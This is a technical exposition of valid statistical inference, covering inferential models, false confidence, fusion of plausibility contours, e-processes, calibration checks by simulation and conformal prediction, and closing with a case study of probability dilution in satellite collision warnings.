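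A conditional inferential model uses the parts of the auxiliary variable that the data reveal. For two readings of the same temperature, X₁ = θ + U₁ and X₂ = θ + U₂, the difference between the readings equals U₁ − U₂, so only the sum of the errors remains unknown. *Conditional inferential models* compares a random square used to predict both errors with a random interval used to predict only the sum. If both readings are 1, the temperatures with plausibility above 0.05 are 1 ± 1.58 with the square and 1 ± 1.39 with the interval. If the readings are 0 and 2, the square gives 1 ± 1.90, while the interval still gives 1 ± 1.39. Ranking by likelihood makes this reduction automatically here, because the likelihood ratio depends on the two readings only through their average.

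These methods do not work for some nuisance parameters. In a clinical trial, patients may leave before the event of interest occurs, and the unknown distribution of leaving times affects how the likelihood ratio varies from sample to sample. Cahoon and Martin (2019), in *Generalized inferential models for censored data*, estimate that distribution from the data and calibrate as if the estimate were correct, so validity holds only approximately, for large samples.

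### Combining valid outputs

Two laboratories may each publish a valid contour for the same temperature but not their readings. Dempster's rule is the traditional way to combine the contours. For consonant belief functions, it multiplies them and divides the product by one minus the conflict.

As with the ten coin tosses, the result is not valid. If both readings are 1, there is no conflict at θ = 1, and the region with plausibility above 0.05 is 1 ± 1.22, narrower than the exact 95% interval from both readings. Over all pairs of readings, the true temperature gets plausibility 0.05 or less about 7% of the time. The problem gets worse with more laboratories, because the intersections that the rule keeps become much shorter than the range over which they are scattered, so few contain any particular temperature. With 400 laboratories, even the best-fitting temperature has a plausibility of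 only about 0.03. Dempster's rule preserves validity in the trivial case where one of the two inputs is vacuous, since it then returns the other input. In other cases, validity has to be checked separately. Martin and Nicholas Syring compared several combination rules in 2019 and concluded that the best available strategy was to reduce the combined data first and build one inferential model from the result.

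That requires the data. Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, gives a method that needs only the contours:

1. Fuse the contours at each θ with some rule, such as the product or the average.
2. Replace the fused number with the probability, if θ is the true value, of a number at least as low.
3. Divide by the highest value, so that some θ has plausibility 1.

The second step is the same calibration that turns a likelihood ratio into a valid contour. The third step can only raise plausibilities, so it cannot break the guarantee. For two independent contours with product c, the second step gives c(1 − ln c), which is Fisher's 1932 method for combining p-values, so a product of 0.05 becomes 0.20.

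The table shows half-widths of the region with plausibility above 0.05, centred on 1 in every case.

| Method | Readings 1 and 1 | Readings 0 and 2 | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for both readings | 1.39 | 1.39 | yes |
| Dempster's rule | 1.22 | 1.33 | no |
| Cella's method, product | 1.68 | 1.78 | yes |
| Cella's method, average | 1.41 | 2.20 | yes |

The average performs almost as well as the full data when the laboratories agree, but badly when they don't. An analyst must choose the rule before seeing the contours, because picking the narrower result afterwards would invalidate the calibration.

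Contours from overlapping data are not independent, so the distribution needed in the second step is unknown. Cella uses results on dependent p-values to show that twice the average of the contours is always safe, as is their minimum multiplied by the number of contours. For two laboratories that both report a reading of 1, doubling the average gives 1 ± 2.24, which is wider than the ±1.96 from one laboratory alone. An analyst who doesn't know how the sources depend on each other may do better to use only one of them.

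Extra information about the sources helps more. Cella simulated three studies of an exponential rate with 3, 6 and 9 observations. The plain average gave 90% intervals with a mean width of 1.26, and weighting the average by each study's precision reduced this to 0.83. A standard large-sample formula gave an even narrower contour in the example data set, but it was not valid with samples this small.

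### Partial prior knowledge

All the formulas so far hold θ fixed and require the guarantee to hold for every possible value, which amounts to knowing nothing about θ beforehand. An engineer often knows something, such as that a cold store is within a degree of freezing at least 95% of the time, without knowing a full prior distribution. Martin's work on partial priors represents this knowledge as the set of all priors that agree with it. Validity becomes

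> P̄{θ lies outside A and Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α} ≤ α, for every A and every α,

where P̄ is the highest probability that any prior in the set gives, over draws of both θ and the data. If the set contains every prior, one of them puts all its weight on the worst θ, and the formula is the original definition of validity. If the set contains a single prior, it is the averaged guarantee that a Bayesian posterior satisfies.

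In the cold store, the range from −1 to 1 is a valid 95% region before anyone reads the thermometer. Its length is 2, compared with 3.92 for the thermometer's interval, but its guarantee is weaker. On a day when the store is at 3 degrees, the range does not contain the temperature. The engineer's knowledge implies only that such days are rare, and the method does not protect against errors in that knowledge.

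Martin's construction also uses the reading. It multiplies the likelihood by a prior contour, which gives how plausible each temperature was beforehand. It then ranks parameter values by the product and calibrates the ranking with P̄. Because θ is now random, strong validity is a stricter requirement than validity for each assertion.

### Dependence on the sampling plan

Like the one-sided p-value for the coin, the contour depends on the sampling plan, because it takes account of results that never occurred. After seven heads in ten tosses, "θ equals 0.5" has plausibility 0.344 if the plan was to toss ten times. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results that fit a fair coin no better than the observed one are three tails in the first three tosses and any sequence of ten or more tosses. Their total probability under a fair coin is 0.215, which is the new plausibility, so belief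 that the coin is unfair rises from 0.656 to 0.785.

This violates the likelihood principle, because the likelihood has the same shape under both plans. Someone who accepts the principle will object that the experimenter's private intentions are not evidence about the coin. Frequentists reply that intentions affect error rates. If an analyst calculates the usual 95% interval after each of ten readings, at least one interval misses the true temperature in 19% of cases. With unlimited readings, a miss is certain to happen eventually.

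Peter Walley tried to satisfy both sides in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle* (2002). The approach replaces a single prior with a large set of priors and reports the highest and lowest posterior probabilities. One such set starts from an ordinary prior and lets any other distribution take over a share ε of its weight. Let m be the average of the likelihood over the ordinary prior. If that prior is continuous, the highest posterior probability of a single value θ is

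> ε L(θ) / (ε L(θ) + (1 − ε) m).

This depends on the data only through the likelihood, so it respects the likelihood principle as long as the choice of prior does not depend on the sampling plan. Its error rate is limited because, if θ is the true value, the ratio m / L(θ) averages at most 1 over samples. By Markov's inequality, the ratio then reaches 20 in at most 5% of samples. With ε = 1/2, the highest posterior probability of the true value is therefore 0.05 or less in at most 5.3% of samples, and ε = 0.513 lowers this limit to 5%. As with a consonant contour, the limit covers all assertions at once.

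The result shows that the two principles do not strictly contradict each other, but the compromise requires more than half of the prior weight to be arbitrary, which makes the regions much wider. With an ordinary normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, a reading of 1 gives a 95% region of 1 ± 3.26 instead of 1 ± 1.96. A poorly chosen prior doesn't break the guarantee, but it widens the region further. If the reading is 50, the half-width is 5.95.

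The ratio m / L(θ) is an e-process, a non-negative quantity that is updated with each observation and has an average of at most 1 if θ is the true value, whatever the stopping rule. Ville's inequality, from 1939, extends Markov's inequality to the whole sequence, so if θ is the true value, the chance that the e-process *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The reciprocal of the e-process, capped at 1, is therefore a contour that stays strongly valid as data arrive. For ten readings that average 1, the ratio above gives an interval of 1 ± 1.14, compared with 1 ± 0.62 for an analyst who fixed the sample size in advance. The wider interval remains valid even if the analyst checks the results after every reading and stops at will.

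Martin's *Regularized e-processes* (2024) uses partial prior knowledge to recover some of that loss. It multiplies the e-process by a factor that is larger where the prior knowledge makes θ implausible, and requires the factor to average at most 1 under every prior consistent with that knowledge. If θ lies in a certain range with probability at least 0.9, for example, the factor could be 0.5 inside the range and 5.5 outside it. A value outside the range drops out of the 95% region once the original e-process reaches about 3.6 instead of 20, while a value inside stays until it reaches 40. Martin proves a version of Ville's inequality for the product, so the guarantee holds at any stopping time, but it now averages over θ, as validity with a partial prior does.

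### Computing the contour

Outside a few standard models, the probability that defines the contour has no formula. The direct method is to choose a value of θ, simulate many data sets from it and count how many fit θ no better than the actual data. With 10,000 simulated data sets, an estimated plausibility of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002. Finding a 95% region requires repeating this over a grid of θ values. With a hundred values per parameter, that takes a million data sets for one parameter and ten billion for three. Martin acknowledges that, until recently, only inefficient methods of this kind were available.

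If the likelihood ratio at the true θ has the same distribution for every θ, as it does for normal data with unknown mean and variance, one set of simulations is enough for the whole grid. Otherwise, the large-sample theorem allows −2 log R to be compared with a chi-square distribution. This is fast and often accurate, but the guarantee is no longer exact. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the approximate plausibility of a fair coin is 0.045 and the exact value is 0.057, so only the approximation excludes the fair coin from the 95% region.

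Martin's recent method replaces most of the grid with random sampling. It draws a level α uniformly between 0 and 1, then a point uniformly from the boundary of the region where the contour is at least α. Finding that boundary exactly would be as hard as the original problem, so Martin encloses the region in an ellipsoid, which the large-sample theorem suggests will fit closely. If the ellipsoid contains the region, the approximation is conservative. The sampled points form a probability distribution that gives each 95% region a probability of 0.95, and one can reconstruct the contour from them.

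These points are easy to misuse because they look like draws from a Bayesian posterior. For the thermometer, the method draws a distance from the reading and then a direction, so the points follow exactly the flat-prior posterior. Counting the share of points that fall in an assertion would therefore bring back false confidence. An analyst who wants the guarantee has to use the points to find the contour, and then take the contour's maximum over the assertion's negation.

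## Testing calibration by simulation and against observed outcomes

The proofs and exact calculations so far cover models that can be solved algebraically. Many methods in use have no proof or exact calculation, and even a method with a proof can be coded incorrectly. In both cases, the usual check is to choose a true parameter value, simulate data from it and count how often the method errs.

### The basic test

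To test a method's belief in one false assertion:

1. Fix a true value θ and an assertion A that is false at θ.
2. Draw a data set from the model with that θ.
3. Apply the method to the data and record its belief in A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. For each u between 0 and 1, plot the share of recorded beliefs that are at most u, and draw the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for comparison.

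The diagonal is the curve for a variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Under validity, belief reaches 1 − α or more in at most a fraction α of samples, so the curve must lie on or above the diagonal. Where it falls below, the method reaches high belief too often. Strong validity can be tested by recording the contour at the true θ in step 3 instead. Low values should then be rare, so the curve must lie on or below the diagonal.

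We can calculate points on these curves exactly for the thermometer. The table shows how often belief reaches each of three levels when the true temperature is 0.

| Belief recorded | Reaches 0.5 | Reaches 0.8 | Reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that validity allows | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Flat prior, "θ is above 0" | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Flat prior, "θ differs from 0 by more than 0.1" | 100% | 100% | 33% |
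| Consonant, "θ differs from 0 by more than 0.1" | 44% | 17% | 4% |
| Consonant, "θ is not 0" | 50% | 20% | 5% |

The flat-prior posterior passes perfectly on one assertion and fails on the next, so a plot for a single assertion is usually evidence about that assertion only. The exception is "θ is not 0", in the last row. It is the largest false assertion, so no other false assertion can get more belief, and one plot of the contour at the true value covers them all. This shortcut doesn't help with an additive posterior that has a density, because the true value has probability zero in every sample and the posterior fails immediately. Anyone who considers that failure trivial has to test other assertions one at a time.

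Cella and Hector (2026), in *Prior- and likelihood-free probabilistic inference with finite-sample calibration guarantees*, run the test both ways. Their method is an inferential model for situations in which we can simulate data but cannot compute the likelihood. They drew 1,000 data sets of 30 pairs from a normal model with a correlation of 0.5 and recorded the contour's value at that true correlation. The values were close to uniform. The method stayed calibrated when it used less suitable summaries of the data, although its contours became wider. A plot of these values tests calibration but does not show how informative a method is.

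The simulation for individual assertions used 500 data sets of 100 observations, drawn from a distribution with skewness parameter g = 2 and tail-weight parameter k = 0.25. It measured belief in three false assertions: "g is between 3 and 4", "k is below 0" and "g/k is above 10". The inferential model passed the calibration test on all three. An approximate Bayesian posterior, built from the prior draws whose simulated data most resembled the observed data, passed on the second and failed on the other two. This posterior gave "g/k is above 10" a probability above 0.5 in about 70% of samples, although the true ratio is 8.

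We cannot tell from the simulation why the posterior failed. The cause may be additivity, the wide uniform priors, or the approximation. The failure on "g is between 3 and 4" is notable because that assertion is an ordinary interval. Interval assertions are safe for normal data with a flat prior, but that result does not extend to a skewed model with 100 observations.

### Singh plots

Wimbush, Gray and Ferson (2021), in *Singhing with Confidence*, apply the same idea to interval coverage. They start from a confidence distribution, a data-dependent distribution whose quantiles are meant to be confidence limits at every level. For each simulated data set, they record the distribution's value at the true parameter, which is the lowest level at which a one-sided interval would contain the truth. They plot these values against the diagonal in a Singh plot, named after the statistician Kesar Singh.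 The plot shows coverage at every level, whereas a conventional simulation estimates it at one level, usually 95%. With 10,000 samples of ten normal observations, the plot for the distribution based on Student's t follows the diagonal almost exactly.

Their first example of failed calibration is estimating a success rate from ten trials, using the Bayesian posterior under the Jeffreys prior, a standard default. Its coverage curve falls below the diagonal in many places, and in their simulation a 45% interval contained the true rate only about 33% of the time. The exact shortfall depends on the true rate. If it is 0.5, the one-sided 45% interval contains it only after six or more successes, which has probability 0.377. At the 50% level, the interval also contains it after five successes, and coverage jumps to 0.623. Because ten trials have only eleven possible counts, the curve rises in steps,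 and no single distribution can make it follow the diagonal.

Wimbush and colleagues therefore replace the single distribution with a pair, the limits that Clopper and Pearson used for their exact intervals. One step-shaped curve stays above the diagonal and the other below, so intervals from the pair have at least their stated coverage but are wider. They also tried to narrow the pair by changing one parameter of its formula, using 20 trials and a true rate of 0.4, but any narrowing pushed the curves across the diagonal.

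These two limits are the belief and plausibility that Dempster's method gives to "θ is at most c". Dempster's belief in "θ is not 0.5", calculated earlier, is at least 0.754 after any ten tosses of a fair coin. The Singh plot does not reveal this because it tests one-sided statements. Similarly, the thermometer's flat-prior posterior has a perfect Singh plot but still has false confidence. A good Singh plot supports using a method for confidence limits, which is what Wimbush and colleagues recommend the plot for, but not for belief in arbitrary assertions.

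Their most practical result concerns ProUCL, the US Environmental Protection Agency's software for environmental data. One option gives an upper confidence limit for a mean, such as a pollutant's average concentration, without assuming a particular distribution. At the 95% level, the limit is the sample mean plus 4.36 standard errors. The factor comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any variable can fall far from its mean. The inequality requires the true standard deviation, but the software uses the sample standard deviation.

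Wimbush and colleagues tested the limit on data that are either zero or one fixed positive value. With five observations and a 20% chance that each was positive, the 95% limit covered the true mean only 67% of the time. The limit fails when all five observations are zero, which happens with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and so is the upper limit. With 30 observations and a 5% chance that each is positive, all are zero in 21% of samples. The software's documentation warns about highly skewed data, but a user with five clean water samples cannot tell whether the warning applies.

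### Simulations of false confidence

The false confidence theorem guarantees that bad assertions exist, but not that anyone would care about them. Carmichael and Williams looked for such assertions in three standard problems of increasing difficulty.

The first case is a single observation drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, with θ equal to 1. They report that the interval from 0.7 to 1.3 has a posterior probability of at most 0.5 in more than 80% of samples. The earlier exact calculation gives 100%, since the probability never exceeds 0.462. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of two events as if they were independent, but both depend on the same observation. A few lines of simulation would expose such an error, and catching errors like this may be the most common use of the basic test.

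The second is the product of two such limits, with true values 10 and 1 and one observation from each distribution. In their simulations, the interval from 4 to 16, which is wider than the true product of 10, practically never had a posterior probability above 0.5. Their formula for the posterior confirms this, with a maximum probability of about 0.47. The false assertion that the product lies below 4 or above 16 is therefore more probable than its negation for every possible pair of observations.

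The third case is the ratio of two normal means, 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio is 10. With 100 observations of each and a standard deviation of 1, the false assertion "the ratio lies outside 6 to 14" had a posterior probability of at least 0.95 in more than 80% of samples. Validity allows this in at most 5% of samples. An average of 100 observations has a standard error of 0.1, as large as one mean and ten times the other, so the data contain almost no information about the ratio. As in the simpler cases, the excluded range is narrow compared with the uncertainty, but few users would realise this about 6 to 14.

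In an ordinary regression example from Martin, the true line is 0.3 + 0.1x, which has its root at x = −3, and the errors have variance 1. The false assertion is that the root lies above −1. Martin took 25 values of x between −2 and 2, simulated 1,000 data sets and computed the posterior under a standard default prior. He then plotted how often the posterior probability of the false assertion exceeds 1 − α, and he describes this rate as very high across the whole range of α.

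The stated values suggest a narrower failure, which at this true value affects moderate beliefs but not near-certain ones. The slope's standard error is about 0.17, larger than the slope itself, so the data give little indication of whether the line rises or falls. Under a flat prior, the false assertion has a probability of about 0.49 even if the estimates equal the true values. By a rough calculation, this probability exceeds 0.5 in more than 60% of samples, although validity allows at most 50%. It can reach 0.95 only when the estimates are more than two standard errors from the truth, which happens in less than 2% of samples.

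Martin calls the plotted curve a lower bound because it comes from one choice of true line, while validity depends on the highest rate over all lines that make the assertion false. A simulation at one parameter value can therefore disprove validity but not establish it.

### What simulation cannot show

Simulation error is the easiest limitation to deal with. A rate p estimated from N data sets has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a true rate of 5%, this is 0.002 with 10,000 data sets, 0.007 with 1,000 and 0.010 with 500. The flat-prior probability that a fair coin favors heads exceeds 0.95 in 5.5% of ten-toss data sets, slightly above the 5% limit. A simulation of 1,000 data sets would usually miss this excess, and one of 10,000 would only just detect it. The whole simulated curve needs a wider margin than a single point. With 95% probability, it stays within about 0.043 of the true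 curve everywhere for 1,000 data sets and within 0.014 for 10,000.

Choosing which true values to simulate is harder. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. With 100 trials, it covers a true rate of 0.5 in 94% of samples but a true rate of 0.01 in only 63%. At the lower rate, 37% of samples contain no successes, and for those the interval shrinks to the single point 0.

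If theory shows that the contour at the truth has the same distribution for every θ, as in the thermometer model, simulating at one value is enough. Otherwise, we are more likely to find the values where calibration is poor if we simulate on a coarse grid and refine it around the worst results. It also helps to add points at the edges of the parameter range, at the boundary of the assertion, and wherever a ratio's denominator is small compared with its error. For counts, coverage jumps whenever θ passes an endpoint of one of the possible intervals, so we should test values just on either side of each endpoint.

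Wimbush and colleagues build a global Singh plot for the success rate in ten trials by simulating 1,000 samples at each of 100 true rates and keeping the worst result at each level. The Clopper–Pearson pair still passed. However, picking the worst result exaggerates failures. If all 100 true error rates were exactly 5%, the highest of the 100 estimates would typically be near 6.7%. Running new samples at the true rate that gave the worst result corrects this.

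Drug regulators have faced the same problem in clinical trials, where they limit the chance of approving a useless drug. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (2022) reports that a 2009 panel at a US Food and Drug Administration forum repeated the view that control of this chance is "unprovable by simulation". The paper provides software for assessing, among other things, whether a grid of simulated values is fine enough.

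In the thermometer example, simulating a grid of temperatures can support a guarantee over a continuous range. For a fixed assertion, a fixed set of readings produces a belief of 0.95 or more. Moving the true temperature by δ degrees changes the probability of any set of readings by at most 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, which is about 0.4δ. If the simulated temperatures are 0.01 degrees apart, every temperature in the range is within 0.005 degrees of one of them, so its error rate differs from the simulated one by at most 0.002. This works only for a bounded range and one assertion. An average of 100 readings would need a grid ten times finer, and each extra parameter multiplies the number of grid points.

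Another way to avoid choosing true values is to draw them from a prior. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains why this is a weaker test. A method that is valid at every fixed θ is also valid on average under any prior, but a method that is valid on average under one prior may not be valid at every θ. Since a posterior is always calibrated on average over its own prior, testing it on values drawn from that prior checks only whether the code computes it correctly.

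Nor does simulation test the model, since the simulated data follow whatever error distribution the analyst assumed.

Many contours are themselves estimated from simulated data, which makes their guarantees only approximate. Cella and Hector remove this error by simulating M data sets at each candidate θ and ranking a summary of the real data among the M simulated summaries, from most unusual to most typical. The contour is this rank divided by M + 1. At the true θ, the real data set comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so each rank is equally likely. The contour at the true θ is therefore α or less with probability at most α, whatever M is. With M = 19, the lowest possible plausibility is 0.05. A larger M makes the contour more informative.

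### Predictions and their outcomes

The same ranking argument works for predictions, where we eventually learn the truth. Suppose we have n past observations and want to predict the next one, Y. Conformal prediction, a machine-learning method, needs no model and assumes only that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. For each candidate value of Y, it adds the candidate to the data, scores how badly each of the n + 1 values fits the rest, and returns the share of values that score at least as high as the candidate.

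Suppose the past values are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and each value's score is its distance from the average of the others. A candidate for the next value gets the share of the six values, itself included, that fit as badly as it does or worse. A candidate of 5 fits best and gets 6/6. A candidate of 7 gets 4/6, because 2, 4 and 9 fit as badly or worse. A candidate of 12 fits worst and gets 1/6. The true next value is equally likely to have any rank, so its share is α or less with probability at most α.

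Users of conformal prediction normally keep only the region of values with shares above α. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, treat the shares as a plausibility contour and take the maximum over an assertion, as in inference about parameters. In the example, "the next value is above 10" has plausibility 1/6, so "the next value is at most 10" has belief 5/6. Their condition for predictions is

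> P{Pl(A) ≤ α and Y falls in A} ≤ α, for every A, every α and every distribution of the data.

The proof is the same as for parameters, with the actual outcome in place of the true θ. It also covers assertions chosen after seeing the past data. Cella and Martin argue that an additive prediction cannot meet the condition unless it depends on the unknown true distribution, but say they have not proved this rigorously. Martin later derived conformal prediction as an inferential model by treating the whole unknown distribution as a nuisance parameter.

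Their simulations show why the model-free guarantee is useful. A flexible Bayesian model, which assumes no fixed shape for the distribution, produced 90% prediction intervals from 20 observations. Over 5,000 data sets, these intervals contained the next value 88% of the time for normal data, 80% for skewed data and 73% for data from the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. With 40 observations, the figures were 92%, 91% and 85%. They then predicted pairs of values from 100 past pairs in 1,000 simulated data sets, with the Bayesian method now assuming normal data.

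| 95% prediction regions | Coverage, normal data | Average area | Coverage, heavy-tailed data | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, assuming normal data | 94.7% | 16.6 | 91.7% | 16.2 |
| Conformal contour | 95.2% | 17.2 | 94.8% | 25.6 |

When the normal model was right, the conformal regions were about 4% larger than the Bayesian ones. When it was wrong, the conformal regions grew and kept their coverage, while the Bayesian regions stayed small and missed too often. The drop in coverage to 91.7% is nearly five standard errors, too large to be chance.

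A similar check works for predictions that give lower and upper probabilities. One repeatedly draws n + 1 values, sets one aside at random and predicts it from the rest. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) calls a method calibrated for an event if the event's frequency lies between the average lower and average upper probabilities. It applies the check to data known only within limits, such as the time of a failure that happened between two inspections. In a simulation the event's true probability is known, so one can compare the averages with it instead and avoid the random error in the frequency.

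With real forecasts, a forecaster can check calibration without stipulating the truth or trusting a model, by counting how many outcomes fell inside the 95% regions. With 400 outcomes, the proportion inside has a standard error of about one percentage point. This result describes only past forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that any inference to future forecasts assumes that they resemble the past ones in some relevant way, and supports that assumption with Hoeffding's inequality. For a random sample of 1,000 forecasts from a larger collection, the inequality gives at most a 1.4% chance that the sample's success rate differs from the collection's by more than five percentage points. But past forecasts are not a random sample of all forecasts, and the bound does not apply if the process drifts.

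Reusing the same past data causes another problem, because the conformal guarantee averages over past data and the next outcome together. A prediction that the next value will be below the largest of 19 past values is right 95% of the time on average, but some sets of 19 have an unusually low maximum. For one set in ten, fewer than 89% of all future values fall below it. Someone who draws 19 values once and makes a thousand predictions from them may therefore see far more than 5% fail.

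Denœux's predictive belief functions deal with this case because their limit on belief applies to each data set separately and fails in at most a share α of data sets. *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets* notes that the likelihood-based version meets this guarantee only approximately, for large samples. For an urn with 28% black balls and 100 draws, the limit holds in at least about 95% of samples, as intended. Outcomes can test the guarantee only if many follow the same data set, because a single outcome does not reveal the probability that produced it.

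## A case from practice: satellite collision warnings

A satellite collision can be observed, unlike the true value of a parameter, but collisions are too rare to check a warning system by counting them. Operators therefore judge each close pass from tracking data alone, usually relying on a collision probability. The odd behaviour of that probability led Balch and colleagues to the false confidence theorem.

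### From tracking data to a collision probability

NASA's (2026) handbook for satellite operators divides the work into three steps. US Space Force units compare each satellite's predicted path with a catalogue of tracked objects, analysts estimate the risk of each close pass, and the operator takes action if the risk is too high. A NASA group called CARA does the second step for the agency's uncrewed satellites. Other operators must do it themselves or hire someone.

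According to NASA's *Appendix N Pc Calculation Approaches*, by far the most common way to compute the probability is a method first published in 1992 for the Space Shuttle:

1. Predict the relative position of the two objects at closest approach, and the size of the likely error.
2. Project both onto the plane at right angles to the relative motion. The pass is so brief that the paths are nearly straight, so only the position in this plane decides whether the objects collide.
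3. Centre a normal distribution on the estimated position of one object.
4. Add up the probability that falls in a disc around the other object. The disc's radius R is the sum of the two objects' radii.

Balch and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the tracking error has the same standard deviation S in every direction of the plane. The third step treats the distribution of this error as a distribution for the true position, which gives the flat-prior posterior for a two-dimensional mean.

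### Probability dilution

Let D be the estimated miss distance. If the objects are small compared with the tracking error, the collision probability is approximately

> (R² / 2S²) × exp(−D² / 2S²).

The first factor is the area of the disc times the peak height of the normal density, and the second is the density at the disc as a fraction of that peak. When S is small, the second factor is close to zero. As S grows, the second factor rises and the first falls. Their product peaks when S is D/√2, about 0.71 times D, and then declines, which is known as probability dilution.

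Suppose two satellites have a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 50 metres. The collision probability is 0.002 with a tracking error of 16 metres, 0.015 with 35 metres, 0.0012 with 200 metres and 0.00002 with 1,600 metres. Taken literally, the last figure implies that the satellites are safer with very poor tracking than with good tracking.

Balch and colleagues explain that the same formula makes sense when the paths themselves are random. If a satellite on a collision course fires a faulty thruster in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely. Worse tracking data do not change the satellite's path, so they do not make a collision less likely.

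For a given S, the probability is highest when the estimate points to a direct hit, so that D is 0. The distance of a two-dimensional normal variable from its centre has density (r/S²) exp(−r²/2S²), and integrating this from 0 to R gives the ceiling

> 1 − exp(−R² / 2S²).

When S is ten times R, the calculated collision probability cannot exceed 0.005, so an analyst will always report a probability of at least 99.5% that the satellites will miss, even if they are on a collision course. Balch and colleagues note that ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across while position errors are usually hundreds of metres, or kilometres for predictions made more than a week ahead.

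### How often an alert threshold detects a collision

Operators know these probabilities are small and act on small values. Balch and colleagues examined the threshold CARA used at the time, which treated an encounter as high risk if its collision probability exceeded 0.00044.

Suppose two satellites are heading for a direct hit. The estimated miss distance then comes entirely from tracking error, and it exceeds D with probability exp(−D²/2S²). The collision probability is roughly the ceiling multiplied by this same expression, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated tracking. The chance that the collision probability is below a threshold t is therefore t divided by the ceiling, or about 2tS²/R².

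| Tracking error S, as a multiple of R | Highest possible collision probability | Direct hits detected at 0.00044 | Direct hits detected at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0050 | 91.2% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 64.8% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0% | 0% |

The 91.2% and 64.8% closely match the simulations of Balch and colleagues, who found a rate of 91.1% for a glancing collision at a ratio of ten. They found that detection falls to zero at a ratio of 33.74, and the formula gives 33.7. For a combined radius of 5 metres, the threshold cannot detect a collision until the tracking error drops below about 170 metres. The last column uses the threshold of 0.0001 that CARA applied more recently, according to Hejduk and Snow's *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (2024). It detects more collisions, but none once the ratio passes 71.

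No single threshold can fix this, because the rate of missed collisions grows with the square of S/R. Keeping that rate at 5% requires a threshold of 0.00025 when S/R is 10 and 0.0000025 when it is 100. Real errors also differ by direction, so each encounter needs its own threshold. Balch and colleagues concluded that the collision probability could in theory serve as a test statistic, but the formulas needed for this did not yet exist.

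For small objects, the calculation above supplies one. Dividing the collision probability by its ceiling gives exp(−D²/2S²), the likelihood-based plausibility of a direct hit, which is exactly calibrated with two parameters. Acting whenever this plausibility is at least 0.05, or equivalently whenever D is at most 2.45 times S, misses 5% of direct hits at any level of tracking error.

### The ellipsoid rule

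As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. Around each predicted position, the analyst draws an ellipsoid that contains the true position with probability 1 − α. The operator manoeuvres whenever the two ellipsoids overlap or come within a distance R of each other. If they stay further apart and the satellites still collide, at least one satellite must be outside its ellipsoid. That happens with probability at most 2α, even if the two tracking errors are related. Ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations have an α of about 0.11%, so the rule fails with probability at most 0.227%.

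This figure is best understood as the chance of missing a collision when one is coming. Balch and colleagues describe it as a cap on the rate of collisions over many encounters, which is true but very loose. In Hejduk and Snow's data, each satellite at heights of 600 to 800 kilometres has roughly 700 screened encounters a year, and a collision in 0.227% of them would mean more than one collision per satellite per year. The actual rate would be far lower, since almost no encounters are on a collision course.

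The guarantee assumes that the errors are normal and unbiased and that the analyst knows their size. Balch and colleagues warn that these assumptions may fail for predictions made too far ahead or from too little data. They also point out that an overlap means only that the data cannot rule out a collision. An operator with time can collect more data to shrink the ellipsoids before deciding.

Separate ellipsoids are wasteful because only the error in the relative position matters. If both satellites are equally well tracked, ellipsoids of four standard deviations can touch at a distance of 5.7 times S. A single ellipse in the plane for the combined error achieves the same 0.227% with a radius of 3.5 times S.

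Even a single ellipse would require many more manoeuvres. Hejduk and Snow used NASA's encounter records from October 2018 to December 2023 to count how often different rules would have required action one day before closest approach. Their ellipse rule used the combined error at three standard deviations. The third column counts the encounters in which the collision probability was below 0.0001 but would have exceeded that threshold if the error had been smaller and the estimated miss distance the same.

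| Lowest height of orbit | Collision probability above 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 only because of dilution | Ellipse touches the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.1 a year | 1.1 a year | 78 a year |
| 350–500 km | 7.8 a year | 3.5 a year | 247 a year |

These are averages for one satellite. At the lower altitudes, the ellipse rule would require about two manoeuvres every three days, which Hejduk and Snow consider more than operators could handle.

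The third column corresponds to a milder remedy from Salvatore Alfano, an aerospace engineer who drew attention to dilution in the early 2000s. It replaces a diluted probability with the highest value that any smaller tracking error would give. The extra workload would be manageable, but Balch and colleagues were unsure whether the method was calibrated. In the simplified model, it is not. The highest value is about R²/(2.718 × D²), which exceeds 0.0001 only if D is less than 61 times R. If the tracking error is 100 times R, only 17% of direct hits produce an estimate that close. The third column therefore undercounts the encounters in which dilution could hide a collision.

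### The operators' reply

Hejduk, Snow and Newman replied for CARA in 2019 in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. They accept that a low probability caused by poor data is not evidence of safety, but they treat such a case as "no conclusion", and the satellite does not manoeuvre. CARA uses the collision probability to identify dangerous encounters. Its null hypothesis, which it holds until evidence overturns it, is that the objects will miss. Manoeuvres interrupt the mission and carry their own risks, such as a stuck thruster, so Hejduk and colleagues want positive evidence of danger before recommending one.

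The simplified model partly supports them. The disc is convex, so "the satellites will collide" is a safe assertion and a high collision probability is trustworthy. But the alert threshold of 0.0001 is not a high probability and does not work as a test of the hypothesis that the objects will miss. If the tracking error is ten times R and the objects will narrowly miss, the alert goes off about 98% of the time, as often as for a direct hit. Data this imprecise can't distinguish the two cases, whichever null hypothesis one chooses.

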